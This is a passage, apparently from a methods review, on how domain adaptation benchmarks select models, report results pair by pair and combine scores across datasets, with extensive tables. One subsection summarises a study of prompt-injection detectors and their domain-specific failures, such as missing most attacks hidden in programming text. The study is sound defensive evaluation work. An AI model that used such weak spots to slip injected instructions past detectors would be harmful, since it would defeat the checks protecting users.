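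On the other hand, the best candidate's accuracy is too high on the smaller datasets. The 93.2% is the highest accuracy among 1,350 models, measured on the same scans used to pick the winner. This target dataset has 391 scans in five folds, so each model is tested on about 78. An accuracy of 90% on 78 scans has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the winner's score is usually partly luck, and a separate test set would show how much. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the largest difference, 10.6 points, because that target has 5,856 X-rays.

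Combining several scores works better than using one. In their paper on algorithm selection, Xiong and colleagues use each score to pick one model from every adaptation method. They average the chosen models' predicted probabilities to give each target image a provisional label, then select the candidate whose predictions best match these labels. This raises the average on the seven pairs from 81.5% to 84.5% and narrows the gap to the best candidate from 9.3 points to 6.4.

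A simpler version skips the nominations. In *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested eight selection methods and found that none reliably avoids the worst model in the pool. They propose EnsV, which combines the predictions of all the candidates and uses the result to choose one. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested EnsV on other image data in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. For photographs to sketches, the model EnsV chooses falls 0.4 points short of the best candidate, and the model source validation chooses falls 0.5 points short. On iWildCam, the shortfalls are 0.9 and 9.8 points. Choosing by agreement can fail when most of the candidates make the same mistake, which is a risk if they all start from the same pretrained network.

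Labelling a few target examples may be more practical. Xiong and colleagues choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on a small labelled sample. With 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the images in the other datasets, the chosen candidates average 79.5%, compared with 78.2% for the best selection score and 78.0% for combining the predictions of many selected models. With only five scans, or 1% of the images, the average falls to 74.8%.

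Labelling even 1% can be a lot of work, since it means more than 260 X-rays for the largest dataset. The results for brain scans are somewhat optimistic because the labelled scans come from the set used to measure accuracy, where 25 scans can be almost a third of the total. A hospital following this approach should keep the scans it uses to choose a model out of the final test.

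## Reading results pair by pair

Publishing only averages can mislead readers, even when every method is tuned fairly. A method with the same average as the unadapted classifier may have changed nothing, or it may have raised scores on some pairs and lowered them on others. The pair-by-pair tables from Lalou and colleagues show which happened.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Subspace alignment finds the directions in which each domain varies most and aligns the source directions with the target ones before training a classifier. In the handwritten-digit pair table, its average accuracy is 0.54, the same as without adaptation. But accuracy rises from 0.66 to 0.71 when MNIST is the source and USPS the target, and falls from 0.43 to 0.36 when they are swapped. The fall is less certain than the rise, because the 0.36 has a standard deviation of 0.11 over the five splits.

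The changes on the mushroom data are larger, and every standard deviation is 0.02 or less.

| Accuracy | Unadapted | Subspace alignment | EntOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging to tapering stalks | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Tapering to enlarging stalks | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

EntOT, the smoothed form of optimal transport, and subspace alignment both have averages within three points of the unadapted classifier's, but each raises the score on one pair and lowers it on the other, by 9 to 15 points. Someone who chose by the average would use EntOT for both pairs. On the pair that goes from tapering to enlarging stalks, EntOT scores 10 points lower than no adaptation and 19 points lower than subspace alignment. A developer with a new pair can't tell in advance which of these two it will resemble, so EntOT's average gain of 3 points is a poor forecast of how it will do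 on that pair.

Researchers call it negative transfer when an adaptation method scores below the unadapted classifier. It is easy to miss in these pair tables because they shade only improvements, so a loss of 14 points has the same white background as no change.

Negative transfer can also be concentrated on the pairs where the unadapted classifier already does better. MapOT, which uses optimal transport without the smoothing, averages 0.51 on Office-Home, compared with 0.56 for the unadapted classifier. It gains 1 to 3 points on the three pairs with clip art as the target, where the unadapted classifier scores only 0.34 to 0.38, but loses 4 to 10 points on the other nine. The average correctly suggests that MapOT is a bad choice overall, but it doesn't show where the losses occur.

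An average over pairs is a fair summary when a method performs consistently across all of them, as Lalou and colleagues report for some methods on 20 Newsgroups.

### When the summary and the pair tables disagree

The average of the pair scores should equal the figure in the main results table, but in this benchmark it sometimes doesn't. For subspace alignment, the main table gives 0.56 on the digits and 0.78 on Mushrooms, while the pair tables give 0.54 and 0.70. The difference is larger for ClassRegOT, a form of optimal transport designed to keep source examples of different classes apart. On Mushrooms, it averages 0.82 in the main table and 0.62 in the pair table. The unadapted classifier scores 0.72 in both, so whether ClassRegOT appears to help or hurt depends on which table is used.

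Lalou and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have compiled the tables from runs with different selection scores. EntOT has the same Mushrooms average in both tables, so its result is a safer example of cancellation. Anyone quoting a pair result from this benchmark should name the table and check whether the table's average matches the one in the summary.

### When the two directions differ

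Swapping source and target changes both the training data and the test data, so a difference in score between the two directions has more than one possible cause. Scores from classifiers trained on the target domain help separate these causes. The table shows results for two Office-Home pairs from a deep network trained on the images.

| | Unadapted | Target-trained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
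| Clip art to product photographs | 0.60 | 0.93 | 33 |
| Product photographs to clip art | 0.31 | 0.78 | 47 |
| Difference in points | 29 | 15 | 14 |

The unadapted network scores 29 points higher on product photographs than on clip art. About half of this difference has little to do with transfer, because networks trained on the target domain also score 15 points higher on product photographs. The remaining 14 points arise because the unadapted network falls further behind the target-trained network on clip art than on product photographs. Without the target-trained scores, a reader might attribute all 29 points to the direction of transfer.

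On the digits, the deep network's unadapted accuracy is 0.94 from MNIST to USPS and 0.76 from USPS to MNIST. Its target-trained score is 0.99 in both directions, so the difference comes from the transfer. Deep CORAL, the neural-network version of CORAL, raises the unadapted scores to 0.97 and 0.89. These gains are 3 and 13 points, but both close somewhat more than half of the gap to the target-trained score. A user who cares about the number of mistakes needs the gain in points, while someone studying how the method works may learn more from the share of the gap it closes.

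### Pairs with little to gain

An average can also make a useful method look weak when most pairs leave it little room to improve. Only three of the twelve Amazon pairs have gaps to target training of more than three points (4, 6 and 6). A method that closed those three gaps and changed nothing else would raise the dataset's average by only (4 + 6 + 6)/12 ≈ 1.3 points. A loss of 1.8 points on each of the other nine pairs would cancel that gain.

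In this case, though, the three pairs with room for improvement lead to much the same conclusion as the whole-dataset average. Linear optimal transport, which has the best average rank of the 20 methods, shifts and reshapes the source data as a whole to match the target's mean and correlations. It changes accuracy on these three pairs by +1, +2 and −1 points, while CORAL changes it by 0, +1 and −3. Both methods average 0.70 on the whole dataset, the same as the unadapted classifier.

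Dilution can affect the gap itself. The table gives results for a deep network on Office-31. DeepJDOT trains the network while using optimal transport to match source features and labels to target features and predictions.

| Pair | Unadapted | DeepJDOT | Target-trained | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website to SLR camera | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 27 | 20 |
| Website to webcam | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 25 | 20 |
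| SLR camera to website | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 26 | 19 |
| SLR camera to webcam | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 5 | 2 |
| Webcam to website | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 25 | 19 |
| Webcam to SLR camera | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 18 | 13 |

The average gap is 18 points, but no single pair is close to that. The four pairs between website and camera pictures have gaps of 25 to 27 points, while the two pairs between the cameras, which show the same objects, have gaps of 5 and 0. Averaging therefore understates the gap between website and camera pictures by about a third, and it also understates DeepJDOT's typical gain on those pairs. These results come from a single outer split, so differences of a point or two mean little.

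### Pairs that no method fixes

Lalou and colleagues identify one Office-31 pair, from SLR camera to website images, as a problem that no adaptation method using ready-made features can solve. The Office-31 average doesn't show this because the easier pairs raise it.

In the deep-network results, DeepJDOT gains 7 points on the same pair but still leaves a gap of 19. Whether a pair's score can be improved therefore depends on the methods and features the benchmark includes. The failure of 20 methods on a pair doesn't prove that the source data lack the necessary information.

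Part of the gap may also come from the amount of training data rather than the shift. If the benchmark used the full Office-31 dataset, the target-trained classifier had more than five times as many labelled examples as the unadapted one. Researchers could measure the effect by retraining the target-trained classifier on a random sample of website pictures as large as the SLR set. If its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.75, for example, 12 of the 26 points would come from the amount of data. An adaptation method might struggle to recover those points however well it aligned the domains.

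If no adaptation method brings a pair's score close to the target-trained score, a user has reason to spend money on target labels instead of trying more methods. The user can find such pairs by comparing the unadapted, adapted and target-trained scores for each pair, but not from the average over pairs.

### Differences between people

In the brain-recording data, averaging the pairs means averaging people. Guessing among the four movements would give an accuracy of about 0.25.

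| Person | Unadapted | CORAL | Target-trained | Gain from CORAL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 11 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 6 | 11 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 2 | 7 |
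| Mean | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 7 | 9 |

Without adaptation, accuracy ranges from 0.39 for person 5 to 0.72 for person 3. The change of session explains little of person 5's low score, because training on the second session gives only 0.41. A better adaptation method probably wouldn't help this person much, but better features or more recordings might. For person 1, the change of session lowers accuracy by 15 points, and CORAL recovers all of them.

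If an interface needs 70% accuracy to be usable, it would work for one person out of nine without adaptation and for four with CORAL (persons 1, 3, 7 and 8). Training on the target would make it work for the same four people. A manufacturer may find this count more useful than the rise in the average from 0.55 to 0.62.

CORAL gains an average of about 10 points for the five people with a gap of at least 10 points, and about 3 points for the other four. It seems to help most where the shift lowered the score most. But both the gain and the gap are calculated by subtracting the same unadapted score, so a score that is low by chance makes both larger, which could explain part of the pattern.

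EntOT averages 0.54, compared with 0.55 for the unadapted classifier, but it widens the gap between the people for whom the interface works and those for whom it doesn't. It adds 5 to 7 points for persons 3, 7 and 8, who already had the highest scores, and takes away 6 to 12 points for persons 2, 4, 5 and 6, with person 4 falling from 0.49 to 0.37. One possible reason for the losses is that optimal transport moves each source recording towards nearby target recordings, which may belong to the wrong movement when a person's movements are hard to tell apart.

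A single split has only about 58 test recordings per person, which is not enough to show any of this. The deep-network results for the same nine people use one outer split, and the target-trained network scores below the unadapted one for four of them. For person 8, the target-trained network scores 0.69 and the unadapted one 0.76, a difference of about four recordings.

### Phones and households

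Negative transfer also appears among the 16 phone pairs tested by Oshima and colleagues, who average ten training runs per pair. Deep CORAL raises the mean accuracy from 0.403 to 0.512. The next table adds DANN, which learns features that make the domains hard to tell apart, and the group's two-stage version of DANN.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Pairs improved | Pairs made worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
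|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.447 | 10 | 6 | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.512 | 12 | 4 | 31.6 | 5.9 |
| Two-stage DANN | 0.508 | 15 | 1 | 23.3 | 5.0 |

Deep CORAL and two-stage DANN have almost the same mean, but Deep CORAL lowers accuracy on four pairs and two-stage DANN on only one. Two of Deep CORAL's losses are smaller than one point and could easily be chance. The other two are 3.5 and 5.9 points. Oshima and colleagues give no standard deviations for these pairs, so readers can't judge how reliable even the larger losses are. Two-stage DANN also has the advantage of learning from unlabelled readings of the target person using the source phone.

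DANN lowers accuracy most on the pair where the unadapted classifier does best, from 0.851 to 0.687, even though it raises average accuracy over all pairs by more than four points. A developer who chose DANN for its average accuracy could make a classifier that already worked well much worse. This is one reason to label a small target sample before replacing an unadapted classifier with an adapted one.

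A single pair can also produce most of an average gain. In the household electricity data, two-stage DANN raises mean accuracy across the 16 pairs from 0.775 to 0.793. It raises accuracy from 0.764 to 0.929 on the pair from house 5 in summer to house 4 in winter. Without that pair, the average gain falls from 1.7 percentage points to 0.7. The method scores below the unadapted classifier on six pairs.

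Oshima and colleagues report that their method beats the unadapted classifier in all eight of their settings and conclude that it is useful in practice. But each comparison uses an average over a dataset's tasks or repeated trials. The pair tables support a weaker conclusion, that the method helps on average but someone adapting to a particular house still runs a substantial risk of losing accuracy.

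In the same tables, positive and negative gaps cancel out when averaged. The average gap to target training in the household data is about 4 points, but the gaps for individual pairs range from −12 to 21. Some of this spread is noise. The target-trained classifier for house 1 in winter scores 0.68 in one row and 0.72 in another, although its training shouldn't depend on the source. If averages of ten runs can differ by nearly 5 points for the same target, a 1-point gain on one household pair is weak evidence of improvement.

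### When one score hides two kinds of error

Even a separate score for each pair can combine errors that matter for different reasons. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) study detectors for prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. These detectors block inputs that look like attacks, so they can fail by missing attacks or by blocking legitimate requests.

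In one study, detectors trained on general text were tested on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless inputs in each domain. One detector, built on the small pretrained language model DistilBERT, has an F1 score of 0.889 for the four domains together. The first two columns below show the study's error rates, averaged over five training runs. The last two show the accuracy that these rates would give with different proportions of attacks.

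| Target domain | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked | Accuracy with 50% attacks | Accuracy with 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 25.4% | 86.9% | 74.8% |
| Financial | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Programming | 56.5% | 2.9% | 70.3% | 96.6% |

The detector is nearly perfect in two domains, but it misses more than half of the attacks in programming text and blocks a quarter of harmless legal text. Someone who saw only the combined F1 score would infer a moderate loss of performance everywhere. Shire and Kim also make this point, and argue that robustness under domain shift isn't a single property.

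Splitting the score by domain helps, but accuracy within one domain still combines missed attacks with harmless text wrongly blocked. On legal text, a detector that blocked nothing harmless but missed 26% of attacks would also have an accuracy of about 87%, though it would cause a law firm very different problems from the other detector.

The mixture also depends on how common attacks are. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, the detector scores worse on programming text than on legal text. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, the order reverses, because the score then depends mostly on false alarms, which are more common on legal text. The detector would score 96.6% on programming text even though it would still miss more than half of the attacks.

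Changing the threshold can't fix both problems at once. A lower threshold would catch more attacks in code, but it would also block at least as much harmless legal text as the current one does. Separate thresholds might help if the system knows which kind of text it is checking.

The legal result also varies widely between training runs, with an average of 25.4% and a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points. A detector trained only once could therefore produce far fewer or far more false alarms than the table suggests.

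### What to report for each pair

For every pair, a useful report gives the unadapted, adapted and target-trained scores, their spread over splits, the class proportions and any missing runs. The table does this for Mushrooms with two adaptation methods, EntOT and MMD-LS. MMD-LS shifts and rescales the source features to bring the source and target distributions closer together.

| | Enlarging to tapering | Tapering to enlarging |
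|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| EntOT | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.01 |
| MMD-LS | 0.85 ± 0.01 | Missing |
| Target-trained | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Larger class in the target | 56% | 54% |

The class proportions show what a classifier could score without learning anything. Lalou and colleagues don't list them for these domains, but readers can infer them from the results for reweighting with Gaussian distributions. That method scores 0.56 and 0.46 with a standard deviation of zero. A classifier that gives every mushroom the same label would produce exactly this result, because each random split keeps the class proportions the same. The larger class must then make up 56% of one target and 54% of the other. Without these proportions, a reader might think 0.56 came from a weak classifier that had learned something. A full report should also give the source proportions,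 so readers can see whether they differ from the target's.

The spread matters because a pair's score is an average over splits. On one of the three Amazon pairs with a real gap, MMD-LS scores 0.61 ± 0.16, compared with 0.72 without adaptation. Some of the five splits must have gone far worse than others, and a user will get only one outcome. Publishing the difference between the adapted and unadapted scores on each split would also help. Both classifiers are tested on the same examples, so a hard split can lower both scores without changing the difference.

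Missing runs can change which method seems best. MMD-LS has the highest Mushrooms average in the main results table, 0.85, but this comes from only one direction. The unadapted classifier's average of 0.72 covers both, so the comparison is unfair. MMD-LS gains 18 points over the unadapted classifier on the direction it completed, but its average would fall below 0.72 if it scored under 0.59 on the other. MMD-LS also has a result for only one direction of Phishing, but the main table leaves that cell empty. A benchmark should treat both cases the same way and say whether a missing run exceeded the time limit, crashed or was impossible for that method.

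If missed cases are more harmful than false alarms, or the reverse, a paper should report the two separately for each score. A full report on 51 pairs and 20 adaptation methods would have more than a thousand rows, so most of it belongs in a data file. The paper can still list each method's average alongside the number of pairs the method improved, the number it made worse and its largest drop in score.

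## Combining scores across pairs and datasets

A developer choosing among 20 adaptation methods needs a few numbers that summarise all 51 pairs. There are several ways to compute these numbers, and they can rank the methods differently. Unless noted, the examples below use accuracies from the main results table of Lalou and colleagues.

### Mean over datasets and mean over pairs

If dataset d has n_d pairs and an average accuracy of a_d, the two simplest summaries are

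mean over datasets = (1/8) Σ a_d

mean over pairs = Σ n_d a_d / 51

Office-Home and Amazon Reviews have 12 pairs each, so together they carry 47% of the weight in the mean over pairs but 25% in the mean over datasets. Each of the two Mushrooms pairs counts six times as much as an Office-Home pair in the mean over datasets.

| | Mean over datasets | Mean over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted classifier | 0.653 | 0.625 |
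| Joint PCA | 0.661 | 0.620 |
| Subspace alignment | 0.691 | 0.653 |
| CORAL | 0.691 | 0.659 |
| Linear optimal transport | 0.709 | 0.671 |
| Target-trained classifier | 0.874 | 0.810 |

CORAL and subspace alignment tie when scores are averaged over datasets. Subspace alignment leads by 15 points on 20 Newsgroups and 6 on Mushrooms, and CORAL offsets this with smaller leads on four other datasets. Averaging over pairs puts CORAL ahead because it gives more weight to Amazon and the brain recordings, where CORAL leads, and removes most of the weight from Mushrooms. The tie also depends on using the main table's score of 0.53 for subspace alignment on the brain recordings, since the pair table gives 0.59.

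Whether joint PCA, which runs PCA on the source and target together before training, appears to help depends on how the scores are averaged. It gains 18 points on 20 Newsgroups but loses 8 on Office-Home, so it scores slightly above the unadapted classifier when averaged over datasets and slightly below it when averaged over pairs.

The mean over pairs estimates accuracy on another pair drawn from the same pool. That pool depends on how finely the builders divided each dataset. If Lalou and colleagues had used ten Amazon categories instead of four, Amazon would have 90 pairs and make up 70% of the mean. Those pairs would also overlap, since each category would appear in 18 of them. The mean over datasets avoids this problem and is a better guide to performance on a new kind of data, but it averages only eight datasets.

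Users who know what data they will have can choose their own weights for the datasets. Someone who works only with text could average the scores on 20 Newsgroups and Amazon, which gives 0.775 for subspace alignment and 0.715 for CORAL. On brain recordings, CORAL scores 0.62 and subspace alignment scores 0.53.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue for this kind of selection. They study methods meant to stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. In published results, the best method on the Waterbirds benchmark is the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues advise users to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem instead of averaging across benchmarks. They judge similarity by how much a reweighted model improves on an ordinary one for the group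 classified worst. This measure is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which helps explain the disagreement. But computing it requires labelled examples from every group, which someone with an unlabelled target doesn't have.

### Equal weight and equal influence

Even in the mean over datasets, datasets where the methods' scores vary more have a larger effect on the ranking. Across the 20 methods, accuracy ranges from 0.54 to 0.97 on 20 Newsgroups but only from 0.55 to 0.70 on Amazon, so 20 Newsgroups can move a method much further up or down the ranking.

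*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) tests for this by replacing some of a task's labels with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order. Suppose half of the 20 Newsgroups test labels were random. With two classes, every score would move halfway towards 0.5, and subspace alignment's lead over CORAL would shrink from 15 points to 7.5. The tie over datasets would then become a lead of 0.9 points for CORAL, even though the order of the two methods would not have changed on any dataset.

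### Average rank

Ranks avoid this problem because shrinking the differences between scores doesn't change their order. On each dataset or pair, a method's rank is 1 plus the number of methods that score higher plus half the number of other methods that tie with it. The average of these ranks shows how a method usually places among its competitors.

The average rank ignores the size of the differences. EntOT beats the unadapted classifier on four datasets and loses on the other four, so if only these two are compared, both have an average rank of 1.5. But EntOT's gains total 35 points and its losses 15, so its mean over the eight datasets is 2.5 points higher. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) object to average rank for this reason in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*. They point out that many people would accept a 90%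 chance of a trivial loss for a 10% chance of a major gain, but that the average rank strongly favours the method without the major gain.

Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Adding a third method to the comparison between EntOT and the unadapted classifier breaks their tie, and either of the two can come out ahead.

| Methods compared | EntOT | Unadapted classifier |
|---|---|---|
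| These two only | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| With nearest-neighbour reweighting | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| With CORAL | 2.13 | 2.31 |

Nearest-neighbour reweighting scores almost the same as the unadapted classifier, so where EntOT loses to one, it usually loses to both and falls to third place. CORAL does well on several of the datasets where EntOT does, so it lowers the unadapted classifier's rank instead of EntOT's.

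A small difference in score can move a method several places in the full benchmark, where six of the seven reweighting methods have mean scores within a point of the unadapted classifier's. On Office-Home, the unadapted classifier and five methods all score 0.56, so a method that scored 0.57 instead of 0.55 would rank above all six instead of below them.

In other fields too, the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compare time series classifiers on 108 datasets. Two of the leading methods, DrCIF and InceptionTime, swap places when a weaker relative of InceptionTime is replaced with a weaker relative of DrCIF. Researchers could therefore promote their own method by entering a weakened copy of it. *From Variability to Stability* (2024), a study of recommender system benchmarks, adds near-copies of existing methods and finds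 that most ways of combining results are stable, but mean ranks are not. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. Adding a model less accurate than all 15 changes the order of the original 15 in 44 of 57 subjects.

The ranks that Lalou and colleagues publish are also hard to reproduce. CORAL ranks better than subspace alignment (5.08 against 7.80), as expected, because it scores higher on more datasets. But nearest-neighbour reweighting ranks better than the unadapted classifier (9.15 against 10.66) despite a lower mean (0.644 against 0.653). Ranks ignore the size of differences, but that can't explain this result, because nearest-neighbour reweighting doesn't beat the unadapted classifier on any real dataset in the main table. The target-trained classifier has the highest average on all eight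 datasets, so ranking by dataset averages would give it a rank of 1, but its published rank is 1.55. Ranking over pairs or splits could explain the 1.55, but the unadapted classifier also ranks above nearest-neighbour reweighting in the pair tables for Mushrooms and the brain recordings. Lalou and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the ranks, so the accuracies are safer to use.

### Why no ranking rule solves this

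A natural alternative is to compare methods two at a time and count the datasets on which each wins. The result for two methods doesn't depend on the others, but the comparisons may not produce a ranking. The main table contains an example of this with EntOT, MMDTarS (the reweighting method for label shift) and label propagation, which uses optimal transport to transfer source labels to the target.

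| Comparison | Datasets won | Datasets lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntOT against MMDTarS | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| MMDTarS against label propagation | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Label propagation against EntOT | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each method beats one of the others and loses to the third, so none is best. Some of these wins are by a single point, so another run could break the cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect. For benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that have to produce an overall ranking from any combination of dataset rankings of three or more methods. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

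- If every dataset ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single dataset always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the datasets order A and B.

Average rank breaks the last condition. Counting wins meets all three but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

Gordienko and colleagues reply that real results need not contain every possible combination of rankings. They give conditions under which majority comparisons produce a consistent order. One is that the methods can be arranged in a line so that, on each dataset, one method ranks best and the others rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three methods, this means the middle one is never the worst. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because each method is worst on one of the datasets (MMDTarS on Office-31, EntOT on Amazon and label propagation on Mushrooms).

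Disagreement between datasets therefore makes a combined ranking fragile. Zhang and Hardt measure the disagreement, which they call diversity, and the fragility, which they call sensitivity, in 18 benchmarks. They score diversity from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings look random. To measure sensitivity, they search for the irrelevant change that reverses the order of the most pairs of models. They randomize labels in benchmarks that average scores and add weaker models to benchmarks that combine ranks. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity is 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks.

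SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, has a diversity of 0.13, and the search reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, has a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54%. These are worst cases, because the search could randomise almost all of a task's labels. When at least half the labels had to stay unchanged, the share of reversed pairs for OpenLLM fell to 13%. A benchmark that combines photographs, text, tables and brain recordings is likely to be diverse too, so small differences in its overall ranking are probably unreliable.

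### Share of the gap closed

Another way to make pairs comparable is to divide a method's gain by the gain available from training on the target:

share of gap closed = (adapted − unadapted) / (target-trained − unadapted)

A share of 0 means that adaptation did not change the score, and a share of 1 means that adaptation did as well as training on labelled target data. Unlike the transfer ratio, the share uses the same kind of classifier throughout. The table shows the share for DeepJDOT on Office-31.

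| Pair | Gain in points | Gap in points | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website to SLR camera | 7 | 27 | 0.26 |
| Website to webcam | 5 | 25 | 0.20 |
| SLR camera to website | 7 | 26 | 0.27 |
| SLR camera to webcam | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Webcam to website | 6 | 25 | 0.24 |
| Webcam to SLR camera | 1 | 0 | Undefined |

Among the five pairs that have a gap, the pair with the smallest gain has the highest share. That share is also the least certain, because rounding in the published accuracies alone could put it anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The five shares average 0.31. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.27, and this method includes all six pairs and gives more weight to those with larger gaps.

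The share of the gap closed is misleading when the gap is negative, meaning that the network scores lower when trained on the target than without adaptation. For person 8 in the brain recordings, the deep network scores 0.76 without adaptation, 0.69 when trained on the target and 0.62 with DeepJDOT. The share is −0.14 / −0.07 = 2, which suggests that DeepJDOT improved the score by twice the gap, when it actually lowered the score by 14 points.

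When a benchmark averages the share of the gap that a method closes on each dataset, a small positive gap on one dataset can reverse the overall conclusion. EntOT loses 8 points on Amazon, where the average gap is only 3, so its share there is −2.7. Its average share over the eight datasets is −0.34, but its total gain divided by the total gap is 0.11. Dividing the totals is safer, and a benchmark should also report the gap in points.

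### The worst pair and the worst group

An average can be high even when a method fails on a few pairs, so some benchmarks report the lowest score. The lowest score makes more sense within one dataset than across several, because accuracies on different datasets aren't directly comparable. An accuracy of 0.40 is poor with two classes but fairly good with 65. The table gives the lowest score for the nine people in the brain recordings, calculated from the pair-by-pair results.

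| | Mean | Lowest person | Largest loss from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted classifier | 0.55 | 0.39 | |
| CORAL | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |
| Linear optimal transport | 0.61 | 0.46 | 1 point |
| Subspace alignment | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1 point |
| EntOT | 0.54 | 0.32 | 12 points |
| Target-trained classifier | 0.64 | 0.41 | |

The target-trained classifier has the highest mean, but its lowest score, for person 5, is below CORAL's. One nearly impossible pair like this can keep every method's minimum low and hide large improvements on other pairs. The largest loss from adaptation is less affected, because it compares each person's adapted score with the same person's unadapted score.

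Noise also biases the minimum downward. Suppose all nine people had a true accuracy of 55%. With 58 test recordings each, the lowest of the nine scores in a single split would be about 45% on average. With 51 such pairs it would be about 40%, so just adding pairs can make a method look less robust. The tenth percentile, the score that 90% of pairs exceed, would still be below the true accuracy, but it would stay at about 47% however many pairs there were, and a single impossible pair wouldn't determine it.

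Koh and colleagues choose between these measures for each dataset in WILDS. For Amazon reviews, they report accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, because there are many reviewers with few reviews each and the lowest score would mostly reflect chance. For satellite images, they report accuracy on the worst region of the world. For online comments, they report accuracy on the worst group, defined by who the comment mentions and whether it is toxic. These regions and groups are fewer and mostly larger, so the lowest score is more reliable.

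*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that improving worst-group accuracy can reduce worst-case precision. Precision is the share of cases assigned to a class that actually belong to it.

| Threshold | Ill patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision for illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 60% | 61% |
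| Lenient | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 90% | 32% |

The lenient threshold raises worst-group accuracy by 30 points, but two thirds of the patients it flags are healthy. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of a follow-up examination.

### Missing runs

Missing runs affect all of these summaries. DASVM has results for only three of the eight real datasets, and all three have two classes. Its mean of 0.85 on those three is close to the target-trained classifier's mean of 0.87 over all eight. On the same three datasets, subspace alignment also averages 0.85, and the unadapted classifier averages 0.74.

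A few missing runs can also change which of two methods scores higher. MMD-LS has no Phishing result in the main table, and its Mushrooms average covers only one direction.

| How to treat the missing runs | MMD-LS | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Average whatever the main table prints | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Use the seven datasets with a figure for both methods | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Use the six datasets where both completed every pair | 0.64 | 0.65 |
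| Use the unadapted score for each missing direction | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Averaging whichever scores are in the table is unfair to MMD-LS, because Phishing is an easy dataset that raises CORAL's average by more than three points. Without Phishing, MMD-LS has the higher average, but only because of its one-sided Mushrooms result. If Mushrooms is also excluded, CORAL again has the higher average.

Substituting the unadapted score makes sense for a developer who would keep the old classifier if adaptation failed. It fills in every missing score and still uses the single directions that MMD-LS completed. But it can make a method look better than it is if the method crashes on the pairs where it would have scored below the unadapted classifier. A benchmark should therefore choose its rule for missing scores before running the methods and report the number of missing runs beside each mean.

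### The case for averages

Despite these problems, a plain average has the advantage that a method's score doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison. CORAL's mean, for example, stays at 0.691 when others are added or removed. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues want benchmarks to order methods by a statistic with this property. They also propose a matrix that compares every two methods directly, so adding a third can't change the result for those two.

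An average is also much less noisy than the result on a single pair. Suppose an adaptation method has no effect, and the measured difference on each pair has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the average over 51 pairs has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but the best of the 51 pairs will show a gain of nearly 7 points by luck. Requiring the average over a fixed list of pairs prevents a researcher from making the method look successful by choosing which pairs to discuss.

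Researchers can still choose the datasets and the performance measure. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) ranks 13 methods under 288 combinations of datasets, performance measure, treatment of failed runs and way of combining results. How the results are combined tends to affect the rankings less than the choice of datasets and measure. A benchmark that publishes a fixed set of datasets, like that of Lalou and colleagues, therefore limits researchers' choices more than one that only prescribes a formula for combining scores.

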